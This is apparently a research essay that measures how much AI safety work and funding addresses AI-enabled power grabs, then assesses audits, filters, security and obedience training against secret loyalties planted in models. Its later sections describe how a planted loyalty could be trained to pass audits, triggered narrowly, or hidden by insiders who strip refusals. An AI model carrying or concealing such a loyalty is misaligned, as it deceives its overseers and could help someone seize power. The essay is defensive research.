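
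This is a serious gap for research on coups. Davidson and colleagues published a report, Hadshar's careers guide is a web page, and *Loyalty Capture* is a preprint, so the tracker could not have included any of them.

The tracker may miss much of the work even on better-established topics. It lists nine papers on control and three on biorisk, but Arb Research estimates that as many as 50 people work on control and as many as 50 on tests of biological and chemical weapons risk. Some of the weapons research is probably listed under dangerous-capability tests, but control has its own subfield and still has few papers. An absence of conference papers on power grabs would therefore be weak evidence that nobody is researching them.

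Databases that include preprints fill part of the gap. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes one with close to 4,000 papers, built by a former quantitative trader new to the field. The trader started with about 350 papers that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had found, then gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude read the 3,000 or so that it had confidently classified as safety papers.

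This method finds plenty of work that never reached a conference, but it favours topics that were well represented in the first 350 papers. A paper on AI-enabled coups that mostly cites political scientists and think-tank reports might not cite three of those 350. The author warns that blog posts are underrepresented, and thinks that most of the papers are not substantive and that academics often write them to earn citations rather than to reduce the danger from AI. If so, a raw count of papers exaggerates how much useful work is done on the established topics.

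*The Guardrail*, a website that collects new preprints daily, also uses a language model to sort them. It has ten main areas, including governance, AI control and agent safety, and 52 narrower tags. Power concentration is not one of the main areas. As with Arb Research's agendas, this probably means that the topic is small, not that nobody works on it.

### Papers from AI companies and their funders

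AI companies deserve separate attention because their leaders might themselves try to concentrate power. The tracker lists 107 safety papers with authors from Google DeepMind, 74 with authors from OpenAI and 51 with authors from Anthropic. Many of these are collaborations led by other organisations. Google DeepMind led only 42 papers, while MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, led 48 and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, led 46. The tracker's creators think they missed about 10% of affiliations.

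In the same search, researchers thank Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. These acknowledgments cover every kind of safety research and don't include grant sizes, so they can't show who pays for work on power concentration. They do suggest that one funder's priorities could strongly affect which unusual topics reach the main conferences.

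Two earlier studies looked more closely at what companies publish. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and assigned each paper to the research approach that fitted it best.

Thirty-one papers were on enhancing human feedback, or finding better ways to train models on people's judgements. Another 19 were on interpretability, 10 on robustness and 9 on safety evaluations. The remaining 11 were on power-seeking (3), honesty (3), systems that are safe by design (2), making models forget dangerous knowledge (2) and model organisms (1). Delaney and colleagues found none on interactions between AI systems or on controlling untrusted AI.

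The three papers on power-seeking are about AI systems that gather resources for themselves, not about people who do. If robustness, safety evaluations and the removal of dangerous knowledge count as misuse research, there are 21 papers (26%) on misuse and 59 (74%) on model behaviour and oversight. Delaney and colleagues limited their study to large-scale accidents and misuse and left out technical tools for AI governance. They might therefore have excluded research on stopping a chief executive from misusing a model, even if a company had published it.

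Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used some of the same data in a larger study. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 383 of them from the companies. This category was broader than Delaney and colleagues' because it included policy and problems with products already on the market.

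| Count | Companies covered | Period | Company safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 |
| Strauss and colleagues | The same, plus Meta and Microsoft | January 2020 to March 2025 | 383 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Conferences from 2019 to 2026 | At most 232 |

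The last figure adds up the three companies' affiliations, so it counts a paper twice if two of the companies worked on it together. The counts differ too much in scope to show a trend. Both dedicated studies of company research end before Davidson and colleagues published their proposals, so neither could have included any response to them.

Strauss and colleagues found that company research was increasingly about alignment and testing, while work on the effects of products in use was scarce. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% at the universities. Their list of neglected subjects does not include power grabs. The closest item is disclosure, which includes audits and testing standards. They counted 7 disclosure papers from companies and 15 from universities, after dividing credit for joint papers.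 Independent audits would matter a great deal if a company's own leadership were the threat, although most of these papers were probably written with other dangers in mind.

Company research also has more influence than a count of papers shows. Across all their research on generative AI, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities averaged 22. One well-known paper from a leading company on detecting secret loyalties might do more to establish the topic than a dozen obscure ones, but it would still count as one paper.

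Companies may have little reason to write that paper. Delaney and colleagues identify three commercial incentives for safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. They don't apply these to power grabs, where the incentives look fairly weak. A company might win customers' trust by showing that its executives cannot secretly control its models, but it would also draw attention to the possibility that they could. Regulation would help only if it required such checks, and few customers would pay extra for a model that disobeys its owner's illegal orders. The research might also limit the power of the people who approve its budget.

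Some relevant work may be unpublished. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to protect a competitive advantage, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing a defence can help attackers get round it. This also applies to checks for secret loyalties, since an insider who knew exactly how auditors test for them could plant one that they would miss.

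## Counting people and money

Research takes months or years to become a conference paper, and some of it never does, so counting people and money can pick up work that counting papers misses. Roughly 1% to 3% of the people in AI safety work on power concentration, and it receives a similar share of the charitable funding. Much of this effort goes into law, journalism and strategy, so the share within technical research is probably nearer 1%. These estimates are rough, and the true share could easily be 0.5% or 2%.

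### A few dozen people

80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people" at a handful of organisations who work on reducing the risk of extreme AI-driven power concentration. It knows of even fewer who do so full time. The count includes every kind of work on the problem, from policy to software that helps citizens reason. A separate informal estimate from 2026 is that perhaps a dozen people work on it full time.

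The two estimates are roughly consistent, but neither is a complete count. Both come from people inside the small community that studies the problem. They would know most of the people who write reports on coups, but could easily overlook an engineer at an AI company who spends two days a week making it harder for colleagues to tamper with training data.

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives a size for the whole field in 2025. It reports about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 500 in governance and policy, based on a survey of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. If "a few dozen" means 36, then:

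$$\frac{12}{1100} \approx 1.1\% \qquad\qquad \frac{36}{1100} \approx 3.3\%$$

The higher figure is too high because it divides a number of people by a number of full-time jobs. If 12 of the 36 people work on power concentration full time and the other 24 spend a quarter of their time on it, they would make up 18 full-time equivalents, or 1.6% of the field. The lower figure is also slightly too high, because the dozen is a 2026 estimate and the field has grown since the survey. At the growth rates EA Crux Project reports, 21% a year for technical work and 30% for governance, the field would have almost 1,400 people by late 2026, and a dozen would be 0.9% of them.

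### How many of them do technical work

These percentages cover policy as well as technical research. Let $N$ be the number of full-time equivalents working on power concentration and $t$ the fraction of their work that is technical. The share of technical AI safety is then:

$$\text{technical share} = \frac{tN}{600}$$

The technical share is lower than the overall share only if $t$ is below 600/1,100, or about 55%. If the people who work on power concentration were as technical as the rest of the field, the two shares would be equal.

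Research on human power concentration is probably mostly non-technical. 80,000 Hours lists six organisations that have researched the problem or are interested in it. Only two, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, are mainly technical research groups, and they spend most of their time on other dangers. Apollo tests models for scheming, and Redwood is best known for AI control. The other four are the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute, the Future of Life Foundation and Forethought, which does strategy research.

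If a quarter of the work is technical, which is an untested guess, 12 to 36 people are equivalent to 3 to 9 technical workers, or 0.5% to 1.5% of 600.

The survey behind the figure of 600 also assigns each of about 70 technical organisations to a category, such as interpretability or evaluations. Only one category is about entrenched power, and its only member is Formation Research, which studies "lock-in", the danger that AI makes some arrangement of power permanent. The survey lists two staff there, or 0.3% of the technical total. Counting only this category is like applying the strict rule to organisations instead of projects, and it has the same weakness, because it leaves out any work Apollo and Redwood do on power grabs. Counting both groups in full would add 29 people and raise the share to about 5%, which is certainly too high, because they mostly study misbehaving AI.

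Counts of three and nine people are small enough that one new team could change them substantially. By one informal estimate, AI safety fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If one in 200 of those fellows went on to work full time on power concentration, the dozen would roughly double.

### The size of the field

The figure of 600 is doubtful. The survey's compiler searched for organisations, visited their websites and guessed how many staff worked on safety. The estimates included 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Readers objected that Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, that several Chinese institutes were missing, and that one university centre listed with 10 staff had about 18. One organisation appeared twice, and removing the duplicate lowered the total only slightly, to 604.

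The larger problem is that many people work on AI safety outside organisations that use the label. A professor who makes language models harder to trick may describe the work as machine learning. One reader noticed that each new version of the survey had raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that the true figure was probably 50% to 100% higher than the latest estimate. That would put technical AI safety at 900 to 1,200 people. Arb Research's estimate of more than 500 staff for iterative alignment alone also suggests that the survey's count is too low.

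EA Crux Project also cites an estimate, which it attributes to 80,000 Hours, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks once company and university researchers are included. If that means 3,000, then 12 to 36 people are 0.4% to 1.2% of the total. These percentages are probably too low. A search thorough enough to find 3,000 people would count anyone who spends part of the week on a relevant problem, and it would presumably find more people working on power concentration too.

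*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, from January 2023, put the number working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It estimated that three quarters of them worked in technical research.

Together, these corrections mostly lower the share. The technical share could exceed 2% only if the field is as small as the survey suggests and more technical researchers work on power concentration than anyone has identified.

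### The Future of Life Institute's programme

Grants are easier to check than headcounts because funders publish many of them. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, invited proposals for reducing power concentration. It offered up to $4 million in total and expected to make grants of $100,000 to $500,000 each, for projects lasting up to three years. 80,000 Hours wrote that, as of September 2025, it knew of only one public grant round on this problem, a $4 million programme that was presumably this one.

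The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* reports that 13 projects received awards and describes nine of them. The funder doesn't sort its grants by the classification in the last column below, so that classification is a judgement about the work.

| Project | What the money is for | Technical? |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Articles on how AI developers gain political and military influence | No |
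| CalMatters and The Markup | Investigations of who controls AI, with data on lobbying and campaign donations | No |
| Authoritarian risk index | Measuring how AI concentrates power under different kinds of government | No |
| Surveillance review | Studying laws and programmes related to AI-enabled mass surveillance | No |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Guidance on weighing national security in antitrust cases about AI | No |
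| Formation Research | Forecasts of lock-in, and a benchmark for the risk that AI systems cause it | Partly |
| Center for AI Safety | A further call for research, on safeguards that are hard to strip from open models | Yes |
| Mila | Simulations for testing defences against AI manipulation of public debate | Yes |
| OpenMined | Software that lets data owners keep control of their data and charge for queries | Yes, but arguably not safety |

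Two to four of the nine are technical, depending on how one classifies Formation Research and OpenMined. None of the nine summaries mentions secret loyalties or the question of whom a model should obey, probably because applications closed on 31 October 2024, about six months before Davidson and colleagues' report on AI-enabled coups came out. The call's suggested topics, such as publicly owned AI, income redistribution, and new ways of finding out what the public wants, suit economists and political scientists better than machine learning researchers.

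The Future of Life Institute funds the Center for AI Safety's project as a remedy for concentrated power, while Arb Research's survey lists nearly the same work as aimed at misuse. The institute reasons that open models could spread access to AI beyond a few rich companies, but only if users cannot remove the safeguards. The argument is sensible, but it means the same experiment could count as dedicated work on power concentration or as misuse research, depending on who funds it.

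The awards vary widely in size, so counting money gives a different result from counting projects. Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* lists $1,661,750, the largest amount given on a separate award page and more than three times the top of the range the funder had expected. *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) lists $315,975, and *Institute for Security and Technology* lists $242,981. A fourth page, *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025), lists $350,000 but does not describe the project. It appeared one day after the Bulletin's page and probably belongs to the same programme.

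These four awards total about $2.57 million, and OpenMined accounts for 65% of that. Most of this money funds technical safety research if OpenMined's software counts as such. None of the rest is known to fund technical work, since the Bulletin is doing journalism, the Institute for Security and Technology is working on antitrust policy, and the fourth project has no description.

OpenMined's planned prototype probably shouldn't count as technical AI safety research on power concentration. It would let news organisations, research institutions and other data providers store their own content, decide who may use it, and receive a payment for each query. This might shift some income and bargaining power away from AI companies, but it would do very little to stop a chief executive who already had a powerful model from using that model to take over a country. The project also isn't research on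 testing, securing or monitoring AI systems, so it falls outside the technical AI safety portfolio.

The 13 awards may have totaled more than the original $4 million. If each of the other nine fell within the expected range of $100,000 to $500,000, they would add $0.9 million to $4.5 million, for a total of $3.5 million to $7.1 million.

The amount awarded may also differ from the amount paid. The grant pages list the amounts that the Future of Life Institute recommended, and for some grants a partner that holds the institute's charitable funds makes the final decision. Even for multi-year projects, the institute commits money one year at a time and pays the next instalment only after a progress report.

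### Comparison with AI safety funding as a whole

Totals for the field are much less certain than the figures for individual grants. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses a language model to summarise its pages, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. The site's *Safety Research & Resources* page gives $150 million to $400 million a year, possibly because it covers more than philanthropy. EA Crux Project has a page with the same title and headcounts, so the two sites shouldn't count as independent evidence.

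Subject to those warnings, the table below compares the Future of Life Institute's $4 million offer with both ranges. Spreading the money over three years is fairer because the totals are annual and the projects could last that long. Treating it all as one year's spending gives a rough ceiling.

| How the $4 million is treated | Share of $110–130 million | Share of $150–400 million |
|---|---|---|
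| Spread over three years | 1.0–1.2% | 0.3–0.9% |
| Spent in one year | 3.1–3.6% | 1.0–2.7% |

If the awards really came to $7.1 million, every figure would rise by about three quarters.

The programme and the totals both include non-technical work. A comparison limited to technical work can use three projects, at the Center for AI Safety, Mila and Formation Research. If each received between $100,000 and $500,000 over three years, together they received $0.1 million to $0.5 million a year. Technical research accounts for 55% of staff. If it also gets 55% of the $120 million in philanthropic funding, it receives about $66 million a year, and the three projects would make up between 0.15% and 0.8% of that. Adding OpenMined would raise the range to between 1.0% and 1.6%.

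OpenMined has also received much larger grants under another heading. Open Philanthropy's *OpenMined software for AI audits* records $6 million for software that gives outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI systems while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, lists another $10,943,400 over two years for work on evaluating frontier models. The technique relies partly on secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a computer chip that let someone test a model without being able to copy it. The second grant averages about $5.5 million a year, more than the Future of Life Institute offered for its entire programme.

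Open Philanthropy made both grants under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI, so the strict rule doesn't count them. Yet they bear more directly on power grabs than the award OpenMined received for reducing power concentration. If an outside auditor can examine a company's best model without the company handing over its secrets, the auditor has a better chance of finding a secret loyalty, and the company has one less excuse to refuse access. The two grants total $16.9 million, about ten times the dedicated award.

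### Money for other kinds of concentrated power

Some foundations spend a good deal on work about concentrated power in the technology industry that is not aimed at AI-enabled coups. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, received $367,500 for a year's work beginning in November 2025, according to Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power*. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a larger effort, in which several recipients get $500,000 each for work on topics such as civil liberties and the harms of digital technology.

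The Future of Life Institute has also continued to support journalism. *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) records $487,000 in funding for an investigation of AI, including the relationship between large technology companies and governments.

The European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing the Global AI & Market Power Fellows* lists eight projects that receive up to $70,000 each. The topics include possible collusion between algorithms in Europe's energy market and the political economy of military AI. There were 201 applicants, which means that far more people want to study AI and corporate power than the few dozen 80,000 Hours refers to.

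Hardly any of this money pays for technical research, and most of it concerns power that companies already have. Adding it all would increase the numerator several times over and make power concentration look well funded, but a fair comparison would also have to add everything foundations spend on the other social effects of AI to the denominator. These grants are better evidence that the broader subject has its own funders and researchers, some of whom might take up the narrower one.

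### Longview's call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute's programme may soon be small compared with newer funding. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, offered initial grants that would typically be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. Projects that went well could receive larger renewals. A second track offered to fund individuals who wanted to move into the field, for example by paying for a postdoctoral position or releasing an academic from teaching.

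If the earlier programme's $4 million lasted three years, it spent an average of about $1.3 million a year, less than a single grant at the top of that range. If one researcher costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, a $2 million grant would employ ten people for a year, almost as many as the dozen who may now work on the subject full time.

Longview listed twelve priority areas, in no particular order. Judging by the examples it gave for each, they can be sorted roughly as follows.

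| Kind of work | Areas |
|---|---|
| Mainly technical | AI integrity and secret loyalties |
| Partly technical | Law-following AI; oversight of AI in government; autonomous weapons; mass surveillance; AI tools for citizens |
| Mainly non-technical | Foundational research; monitoring of current developments; AI company policies; political economy; computing power in democracies; field-building |

One of the twelve areas (8%) is mainly technical. Counting each of the five mixed areas as half technical would raise the share to 3.5 of 12 (29%). Some placements are debatable. Longview says that law-following AI isn't a clear-cut technical problem, because someone must first decide how a model should handle an order that looks valid but that a court might later strike down. The area on company policies is mostly about rules and disclosure, but it also includes installing and auditing technical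 protections against tampering.

Technical projects could receive a larger share of the money than their share of the areas suggests. Legal analysis needs a few salaries, whereas building secretly loyal models and testing ways to detect them also takes computing power. But technical projects could instead receive a smaller share if few machine learning researchers applied, which is possible because so few work on the subject now.

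Longview's grants are easier to classify than the earlier ones because it wanted proposals that focused tightly on extreme power concentration enabled by AI, not on related problems such as AI safety. A project that met this standard would almost always pass the strict rule. A proposal to pay news organisations for their data might well have failed it.

This money should be compared with the whole field's funding in late 2026 and 2027, rather than in 2024. A call for proposals shows what a funder is willing to support, but the spending comes later, and with grants of 6 to 18 months, most of the work would fall in that period. If the field keeps growing, new money for power concentration could raise the topic's share of funding by less than it would have in 2024.

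### Spending that nobody publishes

It is unclear from public grants who pays the few dozen people working on this problem. Of the six organisations that 80,000 Hours names, only the Institute for Law & AI appears in the nine project summaries for the Future of Life Institute's programme, as a partner in the antitrust project. The others must rely mainly on general grants, wealthy individuals or their own funds. 80,000 Hours says more money is available privately, but doesn't say how much.

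General grants are especially hard to classify. If a foundation gives $3 million to a research group with 20 staff, and one of them spends a year on secret loyalties, the public record shows a grant for AI safety and nothing for power concentration. Only the group could report that about $150,000 went to the topic.

AI companies' safety budgets are even harder to determine. The survey lists 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which is probably an undercount. If each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, which is only a guess, the three companies would be spending $85 million, about two thirds to three quarters of the philanthropic total for 2024. Including that money would make the charitable grants for power concentration a smaller share of total safety funding.

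The companies may also be paying for relevant work that outsiders cannot count. For example, requiring two people to approve every change to a company's training code would make it harder for an executive to plant a secret loyalty in a model. The cost would appear in the security budget, if anywhere, and the company might have introduced the rule to stop foreign spies.

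## How the estimate changes when shared techniques are counted

Much technical AI safety research could hinder a power grab as a side effect. A two-person rule for code changes, for example, might do this. The estimates of around 1% leave out nearly all of these benefits, and counting them could raise the share to a third or even half of the field's conference papers. How much they should count depends on whether techniques designed for accidental faults and outside attackers still work against the people in charge.

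### The case that the small share misleads

The alignment audit is the best example of a shared technique. Auditors who search a model's internal workings and training data for a hidden goal don't need to know whether the model picked it up by accident or an executive planted it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues published auditing methods meant for goals that nobody intended. Davidson and colleagues want audits for secret loyalties to build on these methods, which they think apply "even more directly" to planted goals. 80,000 Hours also cites such audits as evidence that work on misalignment and work on power concentration need not come at each other's expense.

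A planted goal may even be easier to find than an accidental one. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a saboteur has to interfere with training from outside, which tends to leave traces in logs, data and code histories. The list of plausible beneficiaries is also fairly short, so auditors can check whether a model favours each of a few dozen executives and officials, whereas an accidental goal could be almost anything. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a paper listed by ICML, also treats the existence of a specific beneficiary as an advantage for defenders.

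Better auditing methods could also expose loyalties planted in older models. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson says that a company planting a loyalty would have to worry that someone might test a stored copy of the model five years later with a better method. That method could come from someone who had never thought about coups.

Security overlaps in a similar way. Strict limits on who can reach a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, make the model harder to steal or alter. In the interview, Davidson also expects capability tests, transparency, whistleblower protection and government AI security institutes to help against both coups and misaligned AI. The main conflict he sees between the two goals is over whether to merge AI development into a single project.

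If this is right, a field could be fairly well prepared for secret loyalties even if hardly anyone in it is assigned to them, because methods developed to detect other problems could also detect secret loyalties.

### Reworking the conference table

None of the AI Safety Research Tracker's subfields is about power concentration, so the share is about 0% if no subfield is credited. The ICML paper on secret loyalties is dedicated to the topic, but it adds only 0.04% if the tracker includes it.

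The broad rule produces very different estimates. Five subfields seem most likely to help against a goal planted in a model: interpretability, monitoring, scheming and deception, control of untrusted models, and model organisms. Red-teaming and safeguards could arguably count too, since a filter that blocks requests for help with a bioweapon might also block requests for help with a coup.

| What receives credit | Papers credited | Share of 2,328 |
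|---|---|---|
| No subfield | 0 | About 0% |
| Monitoring, scheming and deception, control, and model organisms, in full | 101 | 4% |
| The same four plus interpretability, at half weight | 379 | 16% |
| The same five, in full | 758 | 33% |
| The same five plus red-teaming and safeguards, in full | 1,243 | 53% |

All these weights are assumptions. Nobody has measured how much of a typical interpretability paper would still apply if the developer's own chief executive had tampered with the model. The main finding is the size of the gap between the first row and the last. Two people could agree on every paper's label in the database and still disagree about whether the field largely ignores power concentration or spends half its effort on it.

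Most of the 33% comes from interpretability, which accounts for 657 of the 758 papers. Readers who think interpretability will soon let auditors read a model's goals should give it a high weight, while those who regard most of it as basic science with no clear use yet should give it a low one and could end up with an estimate close to 4%.

A weight of one half could mean that half the papers carry over completely and the rest don't carry over at all, or that every paper needs about as much further work as has already gone into it. The formula gives 16% either way, but in the first case defenders could use some of the research now, while in the second they would have to adapt it first.

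### Four questions to ask of a technique

Looking at how a technique would work during an attempted power grab can narrow the range. Four questions are especially useful:

- Who runs it? A plotter can overrule, mislead or dismiss people who work for him.
- Does it treat the developer's leaders as trusted? Many safeguards have an administrator who can turn them off.
- Does it cover models used only inside the company or by the state? In the scenarios of Davidson and colleagues, the dangerous systems are often doing AI research or controlling weapons, where the public never sees them.
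- Would it flag obedience to a harmful order? A model with an open, singular loyalty may have no hidden goal and no malfunction.

The table gives rough answers for four kinds of technique as developers commonly use them. A particular company could do better or worse.

| Technique | Who runs it | Leaders trusted? | Internal and state models covered? | Flags obedience to a harmful order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
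| Alignment audits | Developer, sometimes with outsiders | Usually | Only if auditors get access | Only if the loyalty is hidden |
| Misuse filters | Developer | Yes | Often not | Only for listed kinds of harm |
| Information security | Developer | Often | Inside the company, yes; in government, it depends on the state | No |
| Training for obedience | Developer | Yes | Yes | No, and it makes obedience more likely |

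### Alignment audits

Audits do best on these questions, but they were mostly designed to find goals that arise by accident in ordinary training. A planted loyalty is harder to detect because the person planting it might know how the auditors work and could keep adjusting the model until it passed. The essay on schemer motivations treats this as one of the main differences between planted and accidental goals.

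Davidson makes a similar argument in the AXRP interview. A model that developed a hidden goal by accident would have to work out on its own how to hide it from tests it had never seen. A plotter with a large AI workforce could study the tests at length and train the model to pass them. He therefore expects undetectable secret loyalties to become feasible before undetectable accidental scheming does. If so, an audit that catches accidental goals could still miss planted ones.

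A planted loyalty can also be narrow enough to go undetected. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the model favoured a politician only when the user seemed to hold extreme views that, if acted on, would help that politician.

How the company is organised also matters. Davidson suspects that the staff who shape a model's personality late in training are the best placed to plant a loyalty, and that the alignment team would normally run the tests. If those staff can read the alignment team's code, they can prepare the model to pass the tests without that team's help. Separating the two groups would be technically easy, but a chief executive could presumably order an exception.

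Davidson and colleagues would prefer independent outside auditors to have access to the model's internals, its training data, the code that produced it and the history of changes to that code. If a company refuses, they suggest giving an internal team full access and outsiders less. This fallback would work reasonably well against a rogue engineer but much less well against the person who employs the internal team.

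Auditors also need access to the right model. An audit of the public chatbot can reveal a flaw in an internal system that is designing its own successor only if both systems share that flaw. Davidson and colleagues want outsiders to evaluate the most capable systems before the company uses them internally. Military systems are even harder to audit if, as Davidson expects, weapons run on many specialised models built by contractors as well as AI companies.

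Audits for hidden goals mainly address secret loyalty, one of the three risk factors in the original report on AI-enabled coups. They would do little about open loyalty. If a government buys robots whose written specification puts the president's orders above the law, a perfect auditor would find that the robots follow it exactly. Audits also wouldn't help against a small group with exclusive access to an honest and very capable model.

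Davidson thinks researchers can still adapt most current audit methods, including interpretability, conversational tests and searches of training data, by assuming that somebody is trying to defeat them. But he says very few people have done this, so including existing audit research in the estimate partly counts work that still needs to be done.

### Misuse filters

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, distinguish between users and designers who might get around a model's refusals and filters. Users have to trick the model, while designers can retrain it, and a small amount of further training is often enough to remove its refusals. Commercial models currently refuse some requests from their own designers, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this protection unstable because it depends on the designers having good intentions or being tightly controlled.

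A plotter inside the company may not need to retrain a model, because AI companies sometimes keep versions without guardrails for research. Davidson and colleagues suggest letting staff use these versions only through a system that logs every request, or with permission from several people. A company could also avoid creating them, or delete each one after the test it was made for. Besides stopping a plot already under way, these measures might prevent one from starting. Davidson and colleagues imagine a leader who had never considered a coup until he read in an unrestricted model's output that seizing power was the best way to achieve his aims, along with a plan that left him with plausible deniability.

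Filters would also struggle to recognise the requests. Asking for a nerve gas recipe is suspicious whoever does it, but a plan to influence legislators could be ordinary lobbying, and someone looking for security holes in a military network could want to fix them. A pattern of misuse may become visible only over many sessions, so Davidson and colleagues recommend recording what people do and reviewing it later, along with information about their jobs. Later review works best when a plotter needs a long series of harmful answers, and it may be too late if a model that controls weapons does irreparable damage by complying once.

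Counting the 485 papers on red-teaming and safeguards raises the estimate from 33% to 53%, but they should probably count for much less than the rest. Most probably concern outsiders trying to get past a filter, which is weak protection against someone who can use a copy of the model without it. Some would still help. For instance, research on making models harder to manipulate could make it harder to hack an army's AI systems.

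### Information security

Security is harder to summarise because it covers two fairly different jobs. To stop theft, a company has to control who can read the model's weights, and to prevent tampering, it has to control who can change the weights, the training data or the code. Davidson says in the interview that a lot of security work at AI companies is about theft, and that he would like them to give more priority to preventing tampering.

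Some measures, such as strict access controls, do both jobs. Others help mainly against tampering. Davidson and colleagues propose taking a digital fingerprint of the model when training ends, storing it in several places and checking it regularly. Any later change to the weights would alter the fingerprint. But checking it wouldn't reveal a loyalty planted during training, because the loyalty would already be part of the model when the fingerprint was taken.

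To make planting harder, they would divide the work among four teams. One team would write the model specification, another would write the general code that turns specifications into training data, a third would produce the data for a particular model, and a fourth would train it. Several people would review all the code. Two conspirators could still approve each other's changes, and researchers retrain models so often that an unauthorised change might not stand out.

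Most of this fails if senior executives are exempt, because they may already have the necessary permissions or be able to demand them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) recommends "zero-trust" rules for the training process, under which nobody, including executives, gets access because of rank alone. It also warns that someone who can alter the training process might compromise the software meant to monitor the model.

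Good security also doesn't block an authorised order. If the president is entitled to command a system, access controls will confirm his identity and let the order through. Once a government runs a model on its own computers, it may also control the permissions.

The tracker's 17 subfields don't include information security, so even the 53% figure doesn't count it separately. Including security research would increase both the total and the amount of relevant work, and the share could rise or fall.

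### Training for obedience

Besides possibly helping too little, techniques that train models to do what they are told could make a power grab easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present this as half of a possible dilemma about future AI powerful enough to dominate humanity. In their view, misaligned AI may take power for itself, while aligned AI would give its designers or users more power than anyone can be trusted with. Deliberate misuse on this scale also seems to require a fair amount of alignment, since nobody can carry out a detailed plan using a system that won't follow it.

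They think an AI that firmly aimed to resist misuse might avoid both dangers. But they argue that many current techniques make AI easier to direct without making it reliably resistant to bad directions. The methods that make a model helpful can also be used to replace its goals with worse ones. The creators of constitutional AI, a technique in which a model helps train another model using written principles, acknowledged that it could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

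Corrigibility creates the same difficulty. A corrigible AI lets people change its goals, so its developers could correct a mistaken goal, but they could also replace a good goal with a bad one. An AI with fixed goals would be harder to redirect, but a mistake in those goals would be more dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open whether current training mostly produces fixed goals or a willingness to follow changing instructions.

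Sources disagree about how much alignment research adds to the danger of a power grab. 80,000 Hours notes that people may be less willing to attempt one with AI that might turn on them, which suggests that solving alignment would remove a deterrent. In the AXRP interview, Davidson thinks the effect is small unless everybody knows alignment remains unsolved, because a plotter who was deceived about his AI's loyalty would go ahead anyway. The essay on schemer motivations also argues that the deterrent may be weak, because many plotters might accept a 90% risk of AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

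Davidson's reply is convincing about deterrence, but it doesn't fully answer Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. The deceived plotter still needs AI that follows orders well enough to win, and training for obedience helps provide that whether or not the AI is loyal underneath. But companies have commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions and would pursue the research anyway, so safety researchers may be responsible for only a small part of the added risk.

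### Weights after the four questions

The answers suggest weights well below those needed to reach 33% or 53%. One could give half credit to the 101 papers on monitoring, scheming and deception, control, and model organisms, because many of them already deal with models that conceal something. Interpretability might get a fifth, since it could help auditors but much of it is basic science. Red-teaming and safeguards might get a tenth, because insiders can so often avoid the protections. The calculation is then:

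$$\frac{0.5 \times 101 + 0.2 \times 657 + 0.1 \times 485}{2328} = \frac{230.4}{2328} \approx 10\%$$

Doubling all three weights would raise the estimate from 10% to 20%, and halving them would lower it to 5%. All of these estimates are easier to defend than 53%, but they are still guesses.

This calculation gives no credit to the 457 papers on alignment training, the second-largest subfield. Some may deserve it, for example if they help developers train models to refuse unlawful orders. Others may make models more obedient to whoever is in charge. Giving the whole subfield a weight of −0.5 would subtract 228.5 papers' worth of credit and reduce the estimate to about two papers, or 0.1% of the total. With a negative weight, the result would be a crude estimate of whether the research helps or hurts on balance, rather than a share of research effort. The choice of −0.5 is also as arbitrary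 as the other weights. A weight of +0.5 would be no harder to justify, and it would raise the estimate to about 20%.

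## Research on detecting and preventing secret loyalties

Secret loyalties have the clearest technical research agenda of any part of the power concentration problem. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, an ICML position paper by Kwon and colleagues, sets out this agenda. It argues for a research priority more than it reports results. Much of the proposed work would test whether tools built for accidents and outside attackers also catch a loyalty that someone planted on purpose.

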